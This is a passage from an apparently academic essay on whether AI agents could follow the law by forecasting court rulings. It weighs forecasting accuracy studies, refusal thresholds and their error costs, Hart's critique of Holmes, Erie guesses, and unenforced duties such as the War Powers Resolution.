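| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Katz's method, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
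| Ruger's method, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The last row shows that always guessing "reverse" is right 73 per cent of the time, because the Court reversed 41 of the 56 cases in the test. Neither of the older methods beats that when it uses only what is known at argument, though Katz's reaches 75 per cent if it may also use later facts, such as when the Court ruled. Stiglitz's model was right in 46 cases, five more than the constant guess. It predicted affirmance in nine cases and was right in seven of them, out of fifteen affirmances in all. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in nine about 9 per cent of the time, so this is encouraging but not conclusive evidence of skill. The model beat the human crowd by about three cases, even though the crowd could read commentary and wait until just before the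 ruling. The crowd was clearly better at predicting individual votes. Its strongest members may also do better than its average suggests. Josh Blackman, who founded the league, recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players correctly predicted up to 85 per cent of cases, though in any large league somebody will do well by luck.

Without the oral argument, the model did worse than always guessing the same outcome. Oral argument comes late in a lawsuit, after the parties have spent years turning a dispute into a few precise questions, so the 82 per cent measures how well a machine can predict the outcome of a case that is nearly over. This is a problem for the forecasting approach because an agent must decide before there is any lawsuit, when it has no briefs, lower-court decision or justices' questions to read.

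For an agent with a threshold, calibration matters more than accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Stiglitz checked this by sorting the vote forecasts into ten bands and comparing each band with how the justices voted. The average gap was about six percentage points. He had few observations for whole cases, so he used three bands, and the gap was about nine points. He also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a reversal as 1 and an affirmance as 0. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.16 on cases. Giving every case a 73 per cent chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20, so the model's probabilities are informative, but not very.

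When the model was at least 75 per cent confident in a result, it was right every time. The number of such cases must be small, though, so this is weak evidence that an agent could rely on those forecasts. Stiglitz finds that the forecasts roughly follow a bell curve centred on 65 per cent, which would put about a quarter of them, or fourteen cases, above 75 per cent. A forecaster with a true accuracy of only 81 per cent would still get all fourteen right about one time in twenty. Very few forecasts were close to certain, as one would expect if parties tend to settle hopeless cases before a ruling.

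Accuracy varied by subject. The model correctly predicted 11 of 12 cases on judicial power and all 8 on civil rights, but 12 of 16 on economic activity and only 6 of 10 on criminal procedure. The samples are small, and Stiglitz suggests that defendants facing prison may pursue weaker or stranger arguments than other litigants would. Still, criminal procedure includes the rules on searches, arrests and interrogation, which an agent working for the police would need most.

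Surprisingly, the model did best on cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most contentious decisions. It predicted 90 per cent of the June cases correctly, against 67 per cent of the cases decided from March to May. Stiglitz attributes this to the justices dividing along familiar ideological lines in those June cases. The model had more trouble with technical disputes on which the justices had no settled view. It missed five of the six cases in which the Court unanimously affirmed, apparently because it predicted reversal by default when it found no strong signal.

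Even if the model were perfectly accurate, its forecasts would not establish whether an action was lawful, because it predicts only whether a court will affirm or reverse. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, for instance, a lower court had set aside an agency's action, and the Supreme Court reversed because the challenger had no right to bring the case under the relevant statute. An AI agent working for the agency could have learned from a correct forecast that the challenge would fail, but not whether the action was legal.

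### General-purpose models on the 2025 term

Most agents will run on general-purpose language models rather than a model trained on one court, so it matters how well general-purpose models forecast without special training. Stiglitz cites a study by Amit Haim and colleagues (2026), who simply prompted several of these models about the 2023 term. The models got between 76 and 82 per cent of cases right, slightly less than the human crowd that year.

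Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. They found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted ideological splits far too often, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

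A score can hide this mistake. Suppose a model expects the six conservative justices to outvote the three liberal ones, but the Court rules unanimously for the side the conservatives were expected to favour. The model gets six of the nine votes right and names the correct winner, so its score looks decent even though it has misunderstood what the case was about. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes an earlier trial that suggests the same tendency to expect division. Given the briefs from the 2024 term, a popular AI model predicted unanimous rulings in 21 per cent of cases and 6–3 splits in 42 per cent. The Court was unanimous in 42 per cent.

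An agent planning an act, more than somebody betting on a case, needs a forecast that changes when a legally relevant fact does, for example when the agent learns that an official wants medicine withheld as a punishment and not because of a shortage. A forecaster that relies mainly on the political line-up may give nearly the same answer in both situations. Researchers could test for this by altering one fact at a time, which would be more useful to designers than another accuracy figure. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) makes a related comparison. It has models predict a justice's answer to a yes-or-no legal question from the facts of the case, with and without a profile of that justice's approach drawn from earlier opinions, to measure how much the profile adds. The prompt also includes an instruction not to use the actual opinion, but this cannot remove a ruling from a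 model's training, so the safest tests use cases decided after the training ended.

The four models in Stillwell and Harrington's study date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes systems in which a current model researches a question at length, using search tools and subordinate agents, before giving a probability. Results from older models used alone probably understate how well such a system could forecast a Supreme Court case. It is hard to say by how much, because some of the error comes from the justices, who may not have made up their minds when the forecast is due.

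Single cases are suggestive evidence at best. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned whether police had violated the Constitution by using a geofence warrant, which makes a company hand over location data for phones that were near a crime. After the oral argument, lawyers writing in the National Law Review gave the case materials to three commercial legal AI products, and all three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie. Feldman notes that the Associated Press, by contrast, thought the Court was inclined to allow the warrants. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search. This was closer to the products' prediction than to the Associated Press's reading, though two products had predicted a 5–4 vote and the third a 7–2 vote.

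### Watching a probability move

Prediction markets show how a forecast responds to new evidence. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40 per cent. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, importers challenged tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency powers statute. Two large markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, opened trading on the case on 2 September 2025, and traders eventually staked more than $10 million on it.

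For two months the government's chances on Polymarket stayed between about 40 and 50 per cent, and they hardly moved when the two sides filed their main briefs on 19 September and 20 October. On the morning of 5 November, the day the Court heard argument, they were roughly 40 per cent. They fell as the government's lawyer answered the justices' questions, reaching 18 per cent before the other side had spoken, and then settled at around 25 per cent. They rose to the mid-thirties in January, as the Court still had not ruled, and then dropped again. In February 2026 the Court held that the statute does not authorise tariffs.

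The market predicted the correct outcome, but only a long series of forecasts could show whether probabilities like its 25 per cent are well calibrated. Most of the information behind the forecast came from a single hearing, which lowered the price from about 40 cents to about 25, while the written briefs barely affected it. Stiglitz's model also depended on oral argument.

In October 2025 the government was already collecting the tariffs. An AI agent at the customs service that relied on the market price would have put the chance that they were unlawful at between 50 and 60 per cent. With a 20 per cent threshold for refusing, it would have stopped collecting them. With a 55 per cent threshold, it might have collected them one week and refused the next because traders had changed their minds, even though the law had not changed.

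### Trial courts and everyday conduct

The Supreme Court decides fewer than sixty argued cases a year. The rules that cover almost everything an agent might do are applied by trial courts, tribunals and agencies, if by anyone, and there is much less research on forecasting their decisions. Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, built a dataset of US class actions, lawsuits that a few people bring on behalf of many, because most public datasets came from countries without a common-law system. Medvedeva and McBride report that a model working from the plaintiffs' claims reached 67 per cent accuracy on these cases, and that another study reached 61 per cent using the complaints that open a lawsuit. Both kinds of document give only the plaintiffs' side. The scores are consistent with the view of the legal realist Jerome Frank, who doubted that anyone could forecast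 trials.

More data will help in some areas. *The Judge Variable* (2025), for example, uses 18,937 French child custody rulings. China publishes millions of judgments, and Medvedeva and McBride counted 78 papers on Chinese courts, the most for any country. But documents from before a judgment are much harder to obtain. Courts may keep them on paper, charge for them or release them only for higher courts. A model that learns from judgments alone still has the problem with the facts section.

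High accuracy on routine cases can also be useless. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights rejected 37,289 applications as inadmissible and decided 1,901 by judgment. Anyone who predicted that every application would fail would have been right at least 95 per cent of the time. Many of these applications fail because the applicant missed a deadline, which has no bearing on whether the government violated anyone's rights. An agent that learned from these outcomes could conclude that governments hardly ever break the European Convention on Human Rights.

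Forecasts may be more accurate for ordinary conduct than for Supreme Court cases. People rarely go to court over questions with obvious answers, and the Supreme Court selects from the disputes that remain, so its docket is probably among the hardest material to forecast. A model that forecasts poorly on the meaning of an emergency powers statute may still forecast accurately on whether an agent may forge a signature. This inference is reasonable, but the studies described here do not test it, because they score forecasts against cases that someone thought worth contesting.

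### How accurate would a rule of conduct have to be?

No single accuracy figure would be good enough for every purpose. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 acts that raise a real legal doubt, and 100 of them are unlawful. Its forecaster answers only yes or no and is right 82 per cent of the time, for lawful and unlawful acts alike. The agent refuses 82 of the unlawful acts and commits the other 18. It also refuses 162 of the 900 lawful ones. An agent that never refused anything would be right 90 per cent of the time but would commit all 100 unlawful acts.

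Whether the agent should follow the forecaster or never refuse depends on the two losses that set the threshold, R for refusing a lawful act and W for committing an unlawful one. If W is four times R, the forecaster's mistakes lead to a total loss of 18 × 4 + 162 = 234 units of R, while never refusing leads to a loss of 400. If W equals R, the losses are 180 and 100, so the agent would do better to ignore the forecaster.

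The same arithmetic gives the accuracy above which the forecaster is worth using. When W is four times R, it must be right more than about 69 per cent of the time, which the better systems can reach at the Supreme Court once they have the transcript of the argument. When W and R are equal, it must be right more than 90 per cent of the time. If W is a hundred times R, as it might be where a prisoner's sight is at stake, the sensible default is to refuse every doubtful act, and the forecaster improves on that only if its accuracy exceeds about 92 per cent. No test on documents that predate the ruling has come close to that accuracy.

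Calibrated probabilities can be useful even when the forecaster is often too unsure to give a reliable yes-or-no answer. If the probabilities are correct, an agent that acts only when the chance of an act being unlawful is below its threshold will on average do at least as well as one that always acts or always refuses. In a dangerous setting, it will refuse most of the time. But the calibration has to hold for the kind of act the agent is considering, and at the low probabilities where it decides to go ahead. Checking this takes a great many rulings. If a forecaster gave 56 acts a 5 per cent chance of being unlawful, about three should turn out to be unlawful. If the true chance were 10 per cent, the expected number would be about six, and luck could easily produce either result. A whole Supreme Court term would therefore provide too few rulings to distinguish the two cases, although in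 the second the agent would be breaking the law twice as often as its designers intended.

Stiglitz has begun publishing forecasts of pending Supreme Court cases and proposes doing the same for the federal appeals courts, which decide far more cases. A developer of law-following agents would need the same kind of public record for trial courts, with forecasts based on the facts as they stood before anyone sued.

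## Is a forecast of a ruling the same thing as the law?

If the law is nothing more than what the courts will do, as Holmes held, a forecaster who predicted every ruling correctly would know all the law there is. H.L.A. Hart argued against this definition in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and most legal philosophers now agree with him. He still saw some truth in it, and in the first chapter, *Persistent Questions*, he counts it among the "great exaggerations of some truths about law unduly neglected". Some of his objections have much less force against a machine that uses forecasts only to decide how to act.

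### Hart's objections

A prediction may satisfy a client who asks a lawyer what the law is, but it cannot satisfy the judge who decides the client's case, because the only ruling left to predict is the judge's own. Hart concludes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, his seventh chapter, that the predictive account can at best cover what private people and their advisers say about the law, never what a court says. Alschuler imagines a judge who wants to decide a case according to law and dreams that Holmes tells her the law is a prediction of what she will do. That answer would not tell her how to decide. In Hart's view, a judge who punishes an offender uses the rule as a guide and treats the breach as the reason for the punishment. A spectator might take the same rule as evidence that punishment is likely, but this likelihood is no help to the judge.

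Dissenting opinions raise a similar difficulty. Holmes became famous for his dissents on the US Supreme Court, but his colleagues had already decided the case by the time he wrote one. Alschuler points out that, under Holmes's own definition of law, a dissenter who says the law differs from what the majority decided is always wrong about the law.

The definition also assumes that courts already exist. Hart remarks in *Persistent Questions* that "it takes a law to make an official or a court". He imagines people who understand what decisions and predictions are but have no notion of a rule. They could not tell a court's decision from anybody else's, because someone becomes a judge through a rule that gives their decisions authority. A defender of Holmes could concede that the rules setting up courts are not predictions and apply the theory only to the duties that courts enforce. Hart thinks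 the defender would have to concede more, because prediction theorists usually call statutes "sources" of law and so also need rules about who may make a statute.

To illustrate the point, Alschuler imagines that he and some of his law students take over Micanopy, a small town in Florida, at gunpoint. He could issue decrees and enforce them until the National Guard arrived. The townspeople might learn to predict his decrees very accurately, but he would not be a court.

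Hart's best-known argument against the theory is about a game whose players at first keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, and mostly agree. Later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own statement of the score then no longer affects the result, but the player is still applying the scoring rule, not predicting what the scorer will say. The scorer has a duty to apply the same rule, so if a drunk or careless scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts but the ruling is wrong.

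Hart contrasts ordinary cricket with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game, the players' statements about the score could only be predictions of the scorer's rulings, and the scorer could never make a mistake. Hart thinks real courts are like the scorer in ordinary cricket. A supreme court's rulings are final, but other people can judge them mistaken because the law has a core of settled meaning. He accepts that if the scorer repeatedly ignored the scoring rule and the players put up with it, they would be playing scorer's discretion instead of cricket, and that judges could transform a legal system in the same way. Holmes's definition of law might then fit the resulting system.

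The last objection concerns people who accept the law, and Hart develops it in his fifth chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. He describes someone who watches a traffic signal for a while and reports only that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the red light as a sign of what will happen, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who does not. Hart calls the drivers' perspective the internal point of view and complains that the predictive theory defines it "out of existence".

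Hart also argues that if having a duty meant being likely to suffer for disobeying, it would be a contradiction to say that a man had a duty to report for military service but was in no danger because he had bribed the court. Yet people say such things and understand them. He grants that there would be little point in talking about duties if a legal system hardly ever punished anyone, but that does not make each statement of duty a prediction of punishment.

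Alschuler recalls making this error himself. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using peremptory challenges, which normally require no explanation, to exclude potential jurors because of their race. He and his students spent most of a class listing loopholes and decided that a competent prosecutor could easily evade the ruling. Afterwards, a student who worked in a prosecutor's office told him that the ruling had changed a lot there. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how someone who considers only the likely sanctions can misjudge a law's effect, because many of the people it binds are not trying to evade it.

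### Did Holmes and the realists mean it as a definition?

One reply to Hart, made by Thomas Grey, is that Holmes defined law for practising lawyers, so it does not matter that a judge cannot use the definition. Holmes was speaking at a law school, which gives this reply some support, and Strasser reads Holmes's bad man as a teaching device. A real egoist would care about losing customers or friends, but the bad man considers only what the law will do to him. Strasser thinks Holmes left out conscience and public opinion so that his audience could see the effect of the law by itself.

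Alschuler finds Grey's argument "intriguing but unpersuasive". He notes that Holmes went on using predictive language as a judge, describing law in a 1909 opinion for the Supreme Court as an account of when the state will use force against people through its courts. The bad man, for whom the definition was meant, was also a consumer of law rather than a lawyer. Alschuler has the stronger argument about Holmes. Still, the more modest claim that Grey attributes to Holmes, that prediction is what a person seeking legal advice needs, may be true even if Holmes wanted to say more.

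Hart's chapter on "rule-scepticism" was aimed at people who held that law consists only of decisions and predictions of them, and that talk of legal rules disguises this. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher at the University of Chicago, offers a different defence of the legal realists by denying that they held this view. In *Realism, Hard Positivism, and Conceptual Analysis*, Leiter (2009) calls them "tacit legal positivists" because they mostly identified law by its pedigree, that is, by whether a legislature enacted it or a court laid it down. Someone who complains that statutes and precedents often fail to settle a case must already have some way of telling which texts are statutes and precedents. On this reading, the realists had a theory of how judges decide and assumed an account of what law is, so their claims are compatible with Hart's. In *¿Qué es una teoría realista del derecho?*,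 Leiter goes further and argues that a realist outlook leads to Hart's positivism about which rules are legally valid, together with the view that legal reasoning does not fully determine what judges decide.

Michael Steven Green, who teaches law at William & Mary, thinks the realists did have a predictive theory of law. In *Leiter on the Legal Realists* (2011), he distinguishes two versions. The first reduces the law to particular judgments, so that the law on a dispute is whatever the court rules in it. The second reduces the law to regularities in the behaviour of judges and other officials. He believes the realists advocated the second version, which resembles Llewellyn's "real rules". The first is closer to what Frank said about the law for a particular person.

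The second version handles the scorer example better, since it can count a single ruling as a mistake when it departs from the usual pattern. But an unusual ruling may be right, as when a court corrects a long-standing error. Hart also denies that regular behaviour amounts to a rule. In *Persistent Questions* he observes that people may all go to the cinema every week without anyone thinking that they must. Compared with Leiter's reading, Green's therefore makes the realists more interesting as philosophers but also more open to Hart's objections.

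### A guide instead of a definition

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest in a footnote to their 2025 article that an AI agent could use forecasts of rulings without accepting the theory that the law consists of such forecasts. If they are right, Hart's objections would matter little to the agent's designer, because those objections were about what legal statements mean rather than how to act when the law is uncertain, which is what the footnote addresses.

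In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because the people who made the rule never considered the question and language alone does not answer it. Hart calls this the open texture of rules. In such cases, he says, often the most that anyone can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". He would therefore not have objected to an agent that forecasts rulings about toy cars. But he would have thought it odd for the agent to forecast whether a court would let someone drive a lorry across the grass, because the rule already answers that question.

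His objections still have some force against forecasting as a guide, but some have more than others. The objection about the judge mostly stops applying, because an agent that works for a company or a citizen is predicting someone else's decision. It applies again if the agent makes the decision itself. Suppose a government gave an AI system the final say on claims for disability benefits. If the system tried to predict how the final decision-maker would rule, it would be predicting its own decision. It could use a forecast only if a court could review its decisions.

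The objection that courts depend on rules also holds, but it is usually easy to address. Designers have to tell the agent which bodies are courts, and they cannot identify courts by their power to enforce decrees. An agent with a list of Florida's courts would have ignored Alschuler and his students.

The internal point of view is less of a problem for an agent that forecasts what a court would hold than for one that forecasts what the principal would suffer. Holmes's bad man sees no difference between a $100 tax and a $100 fine unless the law attaches some further consequence to one of them. A court distinguishes them because it must find that someone broke a rule before it upholds the fine. An agent that forecasts this finding can therefore refuse to do what the law forbids and still do what the law only taxes.

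But the forecaster cannot ignore the internal point of view altogether, because the judges it is predicting take that view. Hart compares predicting a court to predicting that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally. The prediction is reliable because players regard the rule as binding on them. Someone who had only counted past moves would predict just as well until the players agreed to change the rule. Legislatures often change the rules. A forecaster that learned only from old rulings would keep predicting the same outcomes after a new statute had made those rulings obsolete, so it needs to read the statute and expect judges to follow it.

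That leaves the objection that a final ruling can be mistaken, which seems to me to survive best. If Holmes was right, a 20 per cent chance that a court will condemn an act is the same thing as a 20 per cent chance that the act is unlawful. If a forecast is only a guide, the two figures can differ. Suppose that a legal question has a right answer and that the court finds it 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. Let q be the probability that the act is unlawful and f the probability that the court will hold it unlawful. Then

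f = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

A forecast of 20 per cent therefore corresponds to a 12.5 per cent chance that the act is unlawful. An agent that refuses whenever the forecast exceeds 20 per cent is stricter than its designers may have realised. Worse, f cannot fall below 10 per cent, because even a lawful act has a 10 per cent chance of losing in court. If the designers set the threshold at 5 per cent because the possible harm was serious, the agent would refuse every act of this kind, including those that were certainly lawful.

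Courts make far fewer mistakes in easy cases, so the distortion from those mistakes would be much smaller there. In hard cases, the designers could correct for it if they knew the court's error rate, but no higher authority checks a supreme court's rulings for errors. And if Hart is right about open texture, some questions have no right answer until a court gives one. The court cannot get those questions wrong, so the uncorrected forecast is the best information available. But an agent would often be unable to tell whether a question already had a right answer.

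### Judges who already forecast

Some American judges have to predict how other judges would rule as part of their ordinary work. Federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states in which the outcome depends entirely on state law. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a train had injured a man walking beside the tracks in Pennsylvania. He wanted the federal court to apply a general common law, under which the railroad would have owed him more care than under Pennsylvania's decisions. The Supreme Court held that federal courts must apply the state's law as its legislature or highest court has declared it, because otherwise the outcome of a case could depend on whether a federal or state court heard it.

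When a state's decisions do not settle a question of state law, a federal court makes an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. It looks at related decisions of that court, rulings by the state's lower courts, and sometimes treatises or the law of other states. The guess decides the case between the parties but does not bind the state's courts, which may reject it in later cases. Many states also allow a federal court to put the question to their highest court. An AI agent could treat its own forecasts as provisional too, although it would rarely have a court to ask.

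A federal judge predicting how a state's highest court will rule may not use every fact that would improve the prediction, so the practice does not fully endorse Holmes's theory, though it might look like it does. O'Keefe and colleagues take an example from Stephen Sachs, a professor at Harvard Law School, in which the swing justice on the state court is easily bribed. It would clearly be improper to base an Erie guess on that fact. If law were simply a prediction of rulings, the justice's weakness for bribes would be excellent evidence of what the law was. Judges exclude it because they are trying to find out how the state court would rule if it did its job. They forecast out of respect for that court's authority over state law, and bribery is no part of that authority. O'Keefe and colleagues want the same restriction on a law-following AI, though it is harder to say which other influences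 on a judge the forecast should leave out.

Whether federal judges should also predict the courts above them is more controversial. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and scholar, argued that the puzzle about judges predicting themselves arises only in a jurisdiction's highest court, because judges on every other court can predict a higher one. Alschuler replies that he has never read an opinion in which Posner worked out which Supreme Court justices held the swing votes and how they were likely to use them. He adds that, as a taxpayer, he would have been less happy with Posner's work if Posner had done this.

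The question is hardest when a lower court faces a precedent that the higher court seems ready to abandon. In 1940 the Supreme Court allowed public schools to expel children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. Two years later, a federal court in West Virginia declined to follow that decision, noting that seven of the justices who took part in it were still on the Court and that four of them had publicly called it unsound. In 1943 the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling and overturned its own precedent, as the lower court had predicted. In later cases, however, the Supreme Court has told lower courts to follow a precedent that directly controls a case, even if other decisions have undermined it, and to leave any overruling to the Supreme Court.

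In *Precedent and Prediction* (1994), Evan Caminker argued that a lower court may sometimes properly act as a proxy for the court above it, by reaching the decision it expects that court to reach. The court hierarchy exists partly to keep the law uniform and correct mistakes, and an accurate prediction does both without an appeal. The losing side does not have to pay for an appeal to get a foreseeable result. If these benefits are part of the reason for obeying higher courts, a judge seems to have reason to consider good evidence of how a higher court will rule, as well as its past decisions.

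Michael Dorf attacked the practice of deciding cases by predicting votes in *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995). His central objection was that it makes the law depend on who holds office. If a justice retires and a successor with different views arrives, a judge who predicts votes may have to decide the same case the other way, although no statute or precedent has changed. Dorf thought this was incompatible with the ideal of a government of laws and not of men, which requires judges to decide on impersonal legal grounds.

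Caminker's argument depends on accuracy, because a wrong prediction causes the appeal it was supposed to prevent. A trial court has to predict before the higher court has seen any briefs or heard any argument, which is when existing forecasting models are least accurate. Better models would strengthen his case but would not answer Dorf's objection. They might even make it more pressing, since some of the best results at the Supreme Court come from models that forecast how each named justice will vote.

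Whether an AI agent should consider who sits on the court when it predicts a ruling depends largely on whom the agent works for. A company's agent that takes account of a new justice is doing what the company's lawyers have always done, and Dorf's complaint was about judges. An agent that decides whether a prisoner receives medicine is exercising public power, and the prisoner could reasonably object if the answer changed because a justice had retired. Its designers could restrict it to predictions based on the court's published reasons. This would probably make it less accurate, but I think the loss is worth accepting when the agent acts for the state.

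### Duties that no court is likely to enforce

A forecast is also little use as a guide if there will never be a ruling. Alschuler gives several examples of unenforced law, and they need different treatment. Someone who murders a homeless man in an empty alley will probably never face a court, but the killing is plainly unlawful. The agent can handle this case by forecasting what a court would hold if it knew the facts, because courts have decided many murder cases. Colorado had a statute that prohibited adultery but set no penalty. A court could have found that someone had broken it, so an agent forecasting findings would count adultery as unlawful there, while Holmes's bad man would not. Where the speed limit is 55 miles per hour, the police may ignore anyone driving below 60. The agent should still report that the limit is 55, though its designers may decide that it need not be stricter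 than the police.

The predictive approach is harder to apply to some government duties because courts are unlikely ever to rule on them. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the approach's most important practical limit. They quote the legal scholar Trevor Morrison on rules that bind the executive branch but are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", meaning a form that a court can decide. Often nobody has suffered the kind of personal injury that would entitle them to sue. In other cases the act is secret, or the officials have immunity.

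The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, generally requires the president to withdraw American forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress has authorised their use. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya beyond that limit, arguing that they were not hostilities. Ten members of the House of Representatives sued. A federal judge ruled that they had no right to bring the case and dismissed it without deciding what "hostilities" meant.

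Suppose an AI agent helping to plan those operations had asked how likely a court was to hold them unlawful. The correct forecast would have been close to zero, and an agent with any ordinary threshold would have carried on. But the forecast would have been that low because of the rules about who may sue, whether or not the president was obeying the statute. The agent should instead have asked how a court would rule if it had to decide whether the operations were lawful. However, there were hardly any rulings from which a forecaster could learn the answer, and nobody could have checked the forecast afterwards.

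The agent might do better to forecast the opinions of the executive branch's lawyers. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Department of Justice, regularly advises on questions that never reach a court, and the executive branch normally treats its opinions as binding. But its authority comes from the president, whose power these duties are supposed to limit. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's agents to reject the president's interpretation of the law. They also note that, under some constitutional theories, the courts do not have the final word on such matters.

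The office's view would not always settle the question either. In the Libya case, its acting head reportedly thought the operations counted as hostilities, but the president sided with other lawyers who disagreed. An agent that correctly forecast the office's advice would have refused to continue, while one that forecast the president's decision would have gone ahead. To choose which to follow, an agent would have had to consider what Congress meant by "hostilities" and whether weeks of air strikes qualified.

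## Does forecasting keep the AI's moral judgment out?

An agent planning the Libya operations would have had to interpret "hostilities" for itself. Where courts rule often, the forecasting approach is meant to spare the agent this work, even when the legal test contains a moral word. A judge may reason morally about whether a punishment is "cruel" or a contract "unconscionable", but the agent only has to predict what the judge will conclude, just as a pollster can report what voters think of the death penalty without having a view on it.

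In its strongest form, the claim is that an AI can have moral opinions without their affecting its forecasts. Suppose two AI systems are equally good forecasters and have the same evidence, but one holds that any bargain between consenting adults is fair and the other that most lending to poor people is exploitative. They should still give the same probability that a court will refuse to enforce a given loan. If one regularly gives too high a probability for loans it disapproves of, the courts' rulings will expose the error, and developers can correct it without deciding which system is right about fairness.

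### Advice from a point of view one does not share

Joseph Raz, the exclusive positivist, described a kind of statement that fits this claim well. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes his main example. An Orthodox Jew who knows little about rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, an expert in it, what he should do, and the friend tells him. Both understand that the Catholic does not think the man ought to do it, and is only stating "how things are from the Jewish Orthodox point of view". Raz called this a detached statement. A meat-eater also makes one when he tells a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. A rabbi could use the same words as the Catholic to make a committed statement, which conveys that the speaker accepts the rule.

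Philosophers disagree about how someone can say "you ought" without meaning it in the ordinary way. McBride reads the Catholic's advice as saying that the man ought either to do what rabbinical law requires or to give up his intention to follow it, so that "ought" governs the whole conditional. He rejects the more obvious reading, "if you intend to follow Orthodox law, you ought to do this", because it lets people create duties just by forming an intention. Anyone who intended to be a serial killer, for example, ought to murder several people. Mullins (2018), in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, argues instead that people who use words like "ought" normally imply that they accept the rule, and that a statement is detached when the speaker or the context cancels this implication. If that is right, an AI agent that tells a shopkeeper "you ought not to enforce this clause" will seem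 to be condemning the clause unless the shopkeeper knows that the agent is reporting how a court would rule.

Raz's examples better support the claim that an agent can speak neutrally about the law than the claim that it can act neutrally. The Catholic gives his advice and leaves the decision to his friend. But an agent that refuses to enforce the clause has acted on the court's view, and the shopkeeper loses the same money whether or not the agent shares that view. In McBride's terms, the designers of a law-following AI have removed one of the agent's two options by not letting it give up its intention to follow the law. They need a reason for that restriction, and the fact that a court would rule a certain way does not give them one.

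The religious example also assumes that the expert can find out what the law requires without moral judgment. McBride accepts that interpreting rabbinical law may, but need not, involve such judgment. Mark Washofsky writes of Jewish law that if no value-neutral method determines which of several answers a rabbi chooses, the law looks like nothing more than the rabbi's will, although people tend to think of law as separate from the views of its judges. A Catholic expert who finds the authorities divided may therefore have to weigh the merits of their answers from inside a tradition that is not his own. He could avoid this by predicting what his friend's rabbi would say, which is the forecasting approach, but someone would first have to tell him which rabbi to predict.

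### One contract, two methods

American law students usually learn about unconscionable contracts from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams, who was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government, bought household goods on credit from a store in Washington, DC. A clause in the contracts kept a balance owing on every item until she had paid for all of them. In 1962 she bought a stereo for about $515 and soon fell behind, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. A federal appeals court held that judges may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, meaning one in which one party lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other.

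Suppose a similar store uses an AI agent to manage its accounts and tells it to reclaim a customer's goods under such a clause. An agent using first-order legal reasoning would first have to decide whether the customer's choice to sign the contract was meaningful, given that she did not understand the clause and no other shop would give her credit. It would then have to decide whether the terms were unreasonable. The store needs security because many of its customers default, but the clause lets it take goods worth far more than the debt. No statute sets a limit on this difference. Earlier rulings offer the agent some guidance, but beyond them it has to use its own sense of fairness.

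A forecasting agent would collect rulings on similar clauses and look for facts associated with each result, such as the size of the print, the customer's schooling, and the value of the goods compared with the debt. It might find that judges had refused enforcement in 14 of the 20 closest cases. After adjusting for how those cases differ from this one, it might estimate a 65 per cent chance that a court would refuse. With a threshold of 20 per cent, it would decline to reclaim the goods, and it would have reached that decision without considering whether the clause was fair.

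The AI would still have to understand what judges think is unfair. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following AI will need at least "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand the content of the law. For a familiar clause, this may involve little more than counting past rulings. If a lender starts using a new clause that lets it disable a borrower's phone remotely, the AI needs more insight. It has to notice that a borrower who loses a phone they need for work is in much the same position as one who has lost their furniture. The philosopher John McDowell argued that an outsider could not learn to apply a community's moral concept to new cases without some grasp of what its members see in it. Even if he was right, the outsider does not have to agree with them. A historian who doesn't believe in witchcraft can still work out which of two women a seventeenth-century court would have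 been more likely to condemn as a witch.

The agent's own morality is more likely to affect its forecasts where rulings are scarce. According to Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, when precedent supports several possible rules equally well, the judge chooses among them by considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle. An agent that knows little about the judge may predict that the judge will choose the rule the agent itself finds most reasonable, which effectively makes the prediction a moral judgment. Developers could detect this by scoring enough forecasts against rulings, but courts rule on few of the questions where it does the most damage.

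### What somebody has to settle before the forecast

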